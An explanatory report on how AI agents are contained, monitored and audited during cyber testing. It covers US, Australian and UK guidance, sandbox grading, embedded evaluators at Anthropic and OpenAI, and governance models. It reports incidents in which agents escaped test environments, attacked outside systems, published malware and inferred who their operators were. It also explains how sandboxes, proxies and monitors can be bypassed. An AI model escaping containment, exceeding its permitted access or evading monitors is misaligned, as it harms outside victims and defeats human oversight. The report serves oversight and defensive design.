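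The American text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), covers control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. These incidents can happen in training, testing or ordinary use, and they need not affect anyone outside the company. The limits can be implicit. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so the lack of a list of permitted targets in the prompts is a weaker reason to say that its incidents didn't count.

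A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Suppose the company tests its coding agent on a copy of the online shop's network. It is a control incident if the agent finds an old password and uses it to enter the company's own mail server. If an engineer discovers that the test machine could have reached the internet all week, but no agent tried, that is a near-miss.

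The definition excludes hijacked agents and models that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave on a signal, because the agencies count their actions as instructed. According to National Law Review, the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. This distinction is sensible for recording how models behave, because a hijacked agent's actions are weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. It is less useful for designing a test environment, since a hijacked agent can escape through an open connection as easily as a reckless one. The operator has to stop the run in both cases, and often won't know the cause at first.

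The definition also excludes orders from "any adversarial source", but it is unclear whether this includes other agents. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were joining others, so two companies could count very different numbers of agents as responsible. They could also disagree about which actions are "significant". The agencies ask each company to set its own severity criteria and leave a common scoring system to future work.

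### The ten practices, from preparation to reporting

The first of two practices for preparation covers technical controls. The evaluator gives the agent only the access it needs and clear instructions about the limits of its task. The agent's network traffic goes through a monitored gateway, if possible only to approved addresses. If possible, the evaluator also uses each machine for only one run, so that one agent can't leave messages or tools for the next.

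NIST, NSA and CISA also want evaluators to look for persistence mechanisms, ways for an agent to keep running or regain access after the evaluator ends the run. They single out any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. They recommend enforcing the company's rules automatically, which matters because agents may act too fast for people to intervene. Participants in a NIST workshop had raised that concern, according to MeriTalk.

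Before relying on these controls, a company should have both people and AI systems attack them. But the agencies advise against using AI attackers where an out-of-scope action could harm critical systems. This restriction is awkward because the models best at finding flaws in containment could also do the most damage after finding one. A company could let them attack an isolated copy of the environment, but the test would miss any flaws that exist only in the original.

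The second practice prepares the staff. They rehearse incidents, set up a channel through which outsiders can report one, and work with independent auditors.

Practices 3 and 4 concern detection. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should define each agent's boundaries and place canaries in the environment. A canary is something nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, such as a fake password on a machine outside the simulated network. If someone tries to use it, the agent has probably got out. Canaries suit hacking tests particularly well, because an agent that stays within its limits shouldn't trigger them, however aggressively it attacks its assigned target.

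Operators should also attack their own monitors. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) interprets the guidance as a warning against relying on AI monitors alone. He reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies had come to rely almost entirely on these monitors because there is too much data for people to read.

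Practices 5 and 6 cover incident response. A company should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or are tampered with. An assessor can test this by disconnecting the monitor during a harmless run and checking whether the run stops. The company should also preserve as much of the model weights and environment as investigators need. This conflicts with using single-use machines unless the evaluator saves a copy before destroying them.

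Before restarting its agents, a company should verify that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work (practice 7). iXBT's *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) adds that investigators should find the root cause as well as fix the flaw the agent exploited, and record any remaining risks. OpenAI's restart in July supports this advice, because agents then misused the replacement service too.

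The last three practices concern reporting to affected parties, the government and the public. Companies must already report cybersecurity incidents to CISA where the law requires it. The agencies also invite them to share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. Reports of near-misses are especially useful to other evaluators, who can check for the same open connection before anyone gets hurt. But a company has little commercial reason to publicise a mistake that nobody outside it noticed.

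### The Australian guidance and UK AISI's rebuilt tests

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) is for organisations that test AI models for their hacking ability or want to use them in cyber defence, which could include a bank trying out an agent for its security team. It does not cover live systems. It uses "harness" more broadly than most evaluators do, to include the monitoring, workflows and infrastructure that constrain the agent.

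ASD warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This is compatible with the American advice to give agents clear instructions. Clearer information restrained Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's reruns, but explicit limits didn't always restrain GPT-6 Astra, so evaluators also need containment that works even if the agent ignores its prompt.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents attacked real people and organisations. It promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during runs, and a review of how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has made all three changes, with support from the NCSC, and can resume most evaluation activity. The paper describes this as the first phase of the work.

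Reviewing test design matters because a faulty test can push an agent towards misconduct, as impossible tasks did at OpenAI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that AISI promised extra checks to ensure its tasks are correctly designed and solvable.

| | NIST, NSA and CISA | ASD | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents; may also apply to deployers | Organisations that test AI for cyber work | Its own evaluations |
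| Network access | Allowlist where possible, with a monitored gateway | Threat modelling of how agents could misuse it | Tighter controls on internet access |
| Instructions and tasks | Prompts that state the limits | No reliance on prompts alone | Checks that tasks are solvable |
| Permissions | Only what the task requires | Limited, with short-lived credentials | Case-by-case justification for internet access |
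| Monitoring and shutdown | Canaries, tested monitors and shutdown policies | Human oversight and tested emergency shutdown | Real-time monitoring that can block actions |
| Resuming after an incident | Working containment and senior leaders' approval | Fixes, and lessons applied to later tests | Three promised changes before the highest-risk tests |

The three agree that an evaluator must be able to stop an agent while it is acting. After the incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, also said that detection after the fact would not be enough. UK AISI's staff needed about an hour to stop every run, and an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 360 actions in that time.

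CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a classifier that Anthropic built for its own tests. It looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic paused external cyber tests for several weeks and resumed them at the end of August, after deploying its new safeguards. The classifier acts early enough to prevent harm, but unlike a firewall that blocks every outside address, it works only if it recognises the attempt.

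### Realism against containment

AISI allowed internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers, which it says had been common practice. A real attacker can download a tool, read about a flaw published that morning or ask for advice on a forum. An agent without internet access can do none of this, so its score may understate the danger. But if an agent with access reaches other people's systems, the owners never agreed to take part, and they bear any harm from the test while the evaluator gets the information.

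Evaluators don't have to choose between a sealed room and the open internet. These designs lie between or near the two extremes.

| Design | What the agent can do | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No connection, with tools copied in beforehand | Use anything the evaluator thought to provide | Tools and information that the evaluator didn't foresee |
| Saved copy of selected websites | Search documentation and install packages from the copy | New material, and sites that respond to the user |
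| Downloads from approved sites through a gateway | Get current tools and information | Most of the web, and some safety if the gateway has a flaw |
| Simulated internet with invented sites and people | Open accounts, publish packages and deceive people | Some realism, and much staff time |
| Live internet with an automatic blocker | Almost everything a real attacker can | Safety when the blocker misses something, and realism when it blocks a harmless action |
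| Live internet with human approval of each request | The same, but slowly | Speed, and a great deal of money |

An allowlist isn't enough, because an agent can attack the approved sites. An agent might need the public Python registry to download tools, but Claude Mythos 5 used that registry to publish malware. A rule that permits downloads and blocks uploads would have stopped this, although an agent can still send data out in the web address it requests. The gateway is also software that an agent can attack. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that OpenAI's agents escaped through an unknown vulnerability in the proxy that gave them access to a package registry.

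Of these designs, only a simulated internet lets an evaluator safely watch an agent publish malware or pressure the maintainer of a software project. However, the agent may recognise the simulation and behave differently. Having a human approve each outside request avoids that problem but is impractical at scale. If an agent made 200 requests in each of 1,000 runs and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each request, the reviews would take about 1,700 hours.

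It is sensible to start testing without an internet connection and add access only when it could change the decision. If the coding agent can already complete the attack that triggers strict safeguards, the company doesn't need to know whether it would do better online. If it fails, the evaluator can repeat the test with a saved copy of the web, then with downloads from approved sites. Comparing the scores would also show how much each restriction reduces the test's realism. That would be a better basis for deciding how much access to allow than the general argument that real attackers have the internet.

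A simulated test environment leaves out attacks that depend on the real internet, such as finding a careless company's password on a public site, but an evaluator can put an equivalent password on a simulated site. The case for live access is strongest when a simulation would miss something that matters for the release decision.

### Grading a sandbox

"The agent ran in a sandbox" can mean that it ran on a locked-down machine with no network connection or in a folder it was merely instructed not to leave. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* recommends a taxonomy from March 2026 that is meant to make the difference measurable. The column's author runs Coder, which sells software for development environments, so he has a commercial interest in better-built sandboxes. The taxonomy is still under community review.

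It divides a sandbox into seven layers and gives each one a score for strength, from 0 to 4, and another for granularity, from 0 to 3. Portability tags record which operating systems and infrastructure the sandbox depends on. The strength scale works as follows:

- 0 means that nothing enforces the limit.
- 1 means that enforcement depends on the agent's cooperation.
- 2 means that software enforces the limit and the agent can't bypass it from inside, but an operator could change it.
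- 3 means that the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limit and nobody can undo it once it is in place.
- 4 means that the limit is structural. A machine with no network hardware would presumably qualify.

Suppose an evaluator hurriedly sets up a container on a rented Linux server and runs the coding agent in it. The strength scores here are illustrative.

| Layer | What she has set up | Strength |
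|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | A container that the kernel separates from the server | 3 |
| Resource limits | Limits on memory and time, which she can change | 2 |
| Filesystem boundary | A kernel rule that confines the agent to one folder | 3 |
| Network boundary | A setting that asks programs to use a filtered proxy | 1 |
| Credentials and secrets | Her cloud password, in a file the agent can read | 0 |
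| Action governance | A prompt that forbids attacks on outside systems | 1 |
| Observability and audit | Logs that the agent could edit | 1 |

The average score is 11/7, or about 1.6, but the agent's easiest way out is more informative. Without breaking the container, which scores 3, the agent can ignore the proxy setting, use her password to log in to the cloud service and start a new machine there.

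She can fix much of this in an afternoon. Adding a firewall outside the container that blocks all traffic except through the proxy raises the network score to 2. Moving the password off the machine prevents the agent from stealing it there, and sending the logs to another computer makes them harder to alter.

The layers also affect one another, so even the lowest score can mislead. If she removed the network connection, the exposed password would still score 0, but the agent could not use it on the cloud service. An assessor should therefore trace possible routes out of the sandbox and use the seven scores as a guide to where to look.

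The strength scale is also limited because it grades the kind of barrier, not the quality of its code. A proxy that the agent shouldn't be able to bypass could score 2 and still contain the sort of flaw that OpenAI's agents found. The TechRadar column argues that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. Stronger inner layers might well have limited the damage, but they wouldn't necessarily have prevented the escape.

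Attacks on the sandbox can supply the missing evidence. SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI published in March 2026, tests whether agents can break out of containers. A sandbox's grade would be more useful if it came with a list of the models that had attacked the sandbox.

An agent can learn more than it should without escaping its sandbox, and a test that checks only for escapes would miss this. In April, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent could use such details to recognise a test or to deceive staff.

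### Victims, identities and records

Neither the American practices nor UK AISI's work is binding on laboratories. In AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it isn't seeking to impose requirements and hopes that best practice can later inform formal standards. NIST developed its practices with feedback from a consortium group on agent monitoring and containment, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Voluntary guidance can appear quickly and change as evaluators learn. Anthropic and UK AISI also paused risky tests when no law required it. But both did so after an incident, and a rule is meant to make companies spend money before one. Phrases such as "where possible" also let a company under commercial pressure decide that an allowlist would take too long.

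Parnes argues that victims are neglected, and he counts incidents to support this. Between July and October, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing, and he estimates that the true number is above 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

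The practices do include a channel for outsiders' reports and notification of affected parties, but these help only if someone notices the incident, which can take months. Parnes cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm one. A victim that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no record left to examine in any of these cases. A standard could require laboratories to notify affected parties within a set time after finding evidence of a breach, but it would also need to require prompt searches for such evidence.

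Parnes also objects that the practices list four places to monitor (the model, the harness, the host machine and the network) but omit the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. The agencies do recommend minimal access and credential management, and they cite a government report on protecting identity tokens. His criticism still applies to detection and investigation, because those measures limit what an agent can open but don't show which agent opened it.

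Giving every test run its own short-lived credentials would be a simple improvement. If one of these passwords appeared in a company's login records, the evaluator could identify the run at once and revoke the password without stopping the other runs. The records would also be harder for the agent to falsify than a log kept on its own machine, because the company's system creates them. This works only for credentials that the evaluator issued, since a login with a stolen password would be recorded under the name of the person it was stolen from.

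Evaluators' records are another weak point. The SC Media column asks whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty configuration three months later could tell a customer which runs used it. To answer, the evaluator would need records of the software version, the settings, who approved them and what changed. Without those records, it may have to search old transcripts, as Anthropic did.

According to SC Media, Irregular has described further work on documenting its set-ups, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its environments. NIST plans to examine how logging and the handling of forensic evidence should change for AI, and could then update its log-management guidance. In the meantime, customers can write record-keeping into their contracts and, before the first run, ask the evaluator to trace one old test back to its exact configuration.

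## Independent audits and embedded evaluators

In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at roughly a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

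An audit checks a company's claims about its models and its own conduct against a standard, using information that outsiders can't see. It can therefore find problems that testing would miss, because a test only measures what a model does. If a company sells a coding agent, for example, an auditor could find out whether the company ran ten tests and published the best three, and whether the model it tested is the one it sells.

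### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for such audits. It proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims, and evaluate their systems and practices against company policies, regulations and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Some of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, research groups that evaluate AI models and could expect work from such a scheme.

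Their main proposal is that auditors should state how much confidence each audit supports, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ mainly in how much time and access the auditors have. With black-box access, auditors can only send a model requests and read its output. Grey-box access lets them see some of its internals, and white-box access lets them see everything, including the weights.

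| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
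| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box; logs, safety arguments and records of decisions; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of results; basic security failures | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors |
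| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes but are much less likely to catch lies. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

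In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors worked out how to protect trade secrets and standardised their methods. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the methods of the time. They thought AAL-3 could be ready in early 2027 at the earliest, and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments started soon.

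An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Frontier laboratories spend far more than that on training a model, so cost is unlikely to stop the largest companies from being audited.

### Two audits of the coding agent

Suppose the company behind the coding agent pays for an AAL-1 audit. For three weeks, the auditors send the agent requests through the same kind of connection that customers use. They switch its classifiers off to measure what the agent can do, then back on to see what the classifiers block. They read the security policy, look over an organisation chart and interview a few managers. They might then report that they found no evidence that the agent can reliably break into a well-defended network.

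An independent audit is useful because the company doesn't choose the tests. But auditors who examine only one system can miss risks in the others the company runs. Suppose the company has twelve versions of an agent, and one that its own engineers use can open the servers that hold the model weights. Auditors who examined a different version could be right about that version but wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake portfolio blindness.

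An AAL-2 audit would last months, and the auditors would examine more of the company. They would rerun a sample of the company's capability tests to see whether they get the same scores. They would read the record of the release decision and ask the people involved whether it is accurate. They would also compare the model they tested with the one customers receive. If the company had chosen the lowest of several estimates, as it might with results like METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol, the auditors would have a good chance of finding the other estimates in its files.

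Auditors who pick three of the twelve versions at random will still miss the engineers' version 75% of the time (9/12). They would do better to start with the versions that have the widest permissions, but that requires a complete list of versions from the company, and at AAL-2 they have limited means of checking whether the list is complete.

For a first release, AAL-1 would cover what the agent can do and whether its safeguards hold. Determining who can reach the weights and what happened during testing needs at least AAL-2, because the evidence is in the company's logs and its employees' memories.

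### Anthropic's evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator within a week. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* lists red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards among Accenture's tasks, with the details "still being worked out".

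METR followed in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague, and that it may release details of model architecture case by case.

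Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom under a three-tier system it is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Only METR has the top tier's employee-like access.

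It is too early to judge how the October terms work, but an earlier project shows why redactions matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about eleven weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

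Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a second auditor who has signed the same confidentiality agreement and could tell the public whether METR's reasoning is sound.

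### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
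| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; separately, its monitors | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not among the terms announced for METR's work |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |
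| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI doesn't define | Some findings public, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's safety committee will receive the full, unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of Apollo's work. These rights are very useful because they let readers tell whether evaluators looked and found nothing or were unable to look.

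Critics focus on assessors' limited access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule will probably deter employees from reporting anything awkward. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

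*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also make it hard for Apollo to publish what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but the events that are easiest to hide often leave no logs for Apollo to check.

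Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and notes that OpenAI admitted METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the admission comes from OpenAI's announcement.

The pilots also leave out much of what a security standard must cover. They concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and none is an audit of how well OpenAI protects its model weights.

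### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors.

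Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by talking to an evaluator. Either way, other staff will be more cautious about answering an assessor's questions. A standard could help avoid such disputes by stating in advance what employees may tell an accredited auditor.

### How far the comparison with financial audit holds

Advocates of AI audits often point to finance, where outsiders have checked companies' confidential accounts for generations. The comparison gives more reason to expect that AI auditors can protect secrets than that they will be independent. Brundage and colleagues note that firms already open their files to financial auditors and possible buyers, sometimes through "clean teams" who see the secrets but take no part in decisions where knowing them could create a conflict of interest.

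A company normally chooses and pays its own financial auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset it. Anthropic likewise chose Accenture and pays it directly, although Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day Anthropic announced the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter saying that, for evaluators to be independent, AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, but nothing public suggests that its pay depends on what it finds.

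Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a conflict of interest because it also earned large consulting fees from Enron. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The same rule in AI would probably bar Accenture from evaluating Anthropic.

Evaluators who take no fee avoid part of the conflict of interest. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, but it does accept access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either. Both still need the companies' permission to do the work, and an evaluator who hopes for broader access later has some reason to be lenient. Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Goodfire's position is even more unusual because Mowshowitz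 cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Anthropic prefers to compare its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside large banks. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that examiners work for a regulator, so a bank can't choose or dismiss them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs adds that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

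Auditors are also scarce. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as investigating incidents and reviewing risk reports, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the public's view of two leading laboratories. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but auditors take years to train, so money alone won't fix the shortage quickly.

More auditors would create a security risk, because each one who knows a laboratory's secrets gives attackers another way to reach them. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents at its own organisation. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive. Laboratories can reduce this risk by keeping the auditors' work on their own hardware, as Anthropic does with METR.

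The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on standards. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that the company didn't write, whereas AI auditors mostly have the company's own policy, which may require only "appropriate" security and which the company can rewrite. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This will help readers judge how freely Transluce could work, but it doesn't set a level of security that OpenAI must reach.

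### Laws and remedies

Legislators have started to address auditors, chiefly through Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor registry. A registry alone lists who offers audits, without the evidence of competence that accreditation provides. Other state laws deal mainly with developers, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Brundage and colleagues judge that these two laws fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. An auditor who checked the coding agent's maker against those laws alone could therefore miss some of the harm the agent might do to other people's networks.

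Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors in tiers, with endorsements for specialities such as security. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't seek out a lenient one, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Governments could create demand for audits by requiring them for the AI they buy.

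*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own published principles include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit immediately, but less sense for a finding that the company ignored its own release rules, which nobody can exploit. A standard should therefore limit the delay to exploitable flaws and set a deadline.

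The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment on environmental audits there. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less.

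The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show whether central payment would have been enough without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also much easier to measure twice than the security of an AI company, but parts of an AI audit can be repeated. A second evaluator could rerun a random tenth of the capability tests and repeat a sample of the attacks, and the accrediting body could publish how often the two evaluators disagreed. Assigning auditors at random is harder while so few organisations can do the work, though a pool of even five or six would stop a laboratory from always choosing the same one.

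## Who turns the evidence into a standard

Auditors can only hold a company to existing rules, and companies still write most of the rules for frontier AI themselves. To create a shared standard, someone has to decide how many attacks a coding agent must withstand, which thieves its developer must keep out, and what happens if the developer fails to meet these requirements. A legislature, a government that buys AI, or a consortium of developers could make these decisions, or each developer could make its own with some official help.

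### RAND's study of other industries

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared these four options for RAND in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They studied how the United States enforces security rules in other fields, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care, payment cards and defence contracting. They count seven such regimes in the text but list eight in the overview table. They also reviewed the literature and, in early 2025, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

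They concluded that a regime needs a leader with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for failure. Regimes that lacked one of these had more gaps in their security.

Few of the study's interviewees worked at AI laboratories at the time. There was also little public data on how secure the regulated firms were, so the team couldn't determine which approach produces the best security. The ratings below are therefore informed judgements.

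| Model | Who sets the rules | Heaviest sanction | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced rules | A regulator created by Congress | Large fines, or a halt to training or deployment | High | High | High |
| Government authorisation of suppliers | A federal purchasing programme | Loss of government business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium | Public loss of the certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
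| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | None | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first model, a developer's duties would depend on how much computing power it used to train its model. Developers in the top tier would have to undergo government penetration tests, report serious security incidents within 72 hours, and have a plan to resist attacks by states. Training compute is easy to count, but it measures danger imperfectly, since UK AISI found that the same model can do much more with a larger budget at the time of use.

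Mitch and colleagues suggest that fines for the worst violations could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to about 2% of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue would pay at most $1 million, even if its model were just as dangerous. For young companies, the power to halt training would matter much more than the fines.

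The second model would apply only to companies that want federal customers. An accredited assessor would examine the developer's security, and the government could withdraw its authorisation later. Models that handle Secret or Top Secret data would need the equivalent of SL5. That would probably rule out every current model, given that the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. The maker of the coding agent could avoid the rules by selling only to private firms.

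In the third model, a consortium of developers and security experts would write the standard. Government representatives would take part but have no vote. The consortium would also accredit auditors, settle disputes and list certified models in a public register. Companies could choose whether to join, but members would have to follow the rules.

In the fourth model, the government would help to develop technical standards, share intelligence about attackers, vet staff and test companies' defences, but there would be no common rules to enforce. Government testers can spend longer on a test than commercial ones. A CISA team once spent eight months attacking a single federal agency, whereas commercial engagements usually last two or three months. But government teams are short of staff, and CISA's teams lost people in early 2025.

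### What the precedents support

The electricity industry offers a precedent for a consortium gaining legal powers. After a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry formed a body to write voluntary reliability rules. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and the body asked Congress for the power to enforce them. Congress agreed in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The body now develops standards that a federal regulator approves and makes mandatory.

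Payment cards are a more encouraging precedent for industry leadership, because card companies agreed on security rules for merchants and payment processors without waiting for a law. Mitch and colleagues say that enforcement in both industries relies on government-authorised powers, but their comparison lists no statute behind the card rules. Card companies' contracts give them leverage because most shops can't afford to stop taking cards. An AI consortium could gain similar leverage if cloud providers, insurers or large customers refused to deal with uncertified developers.

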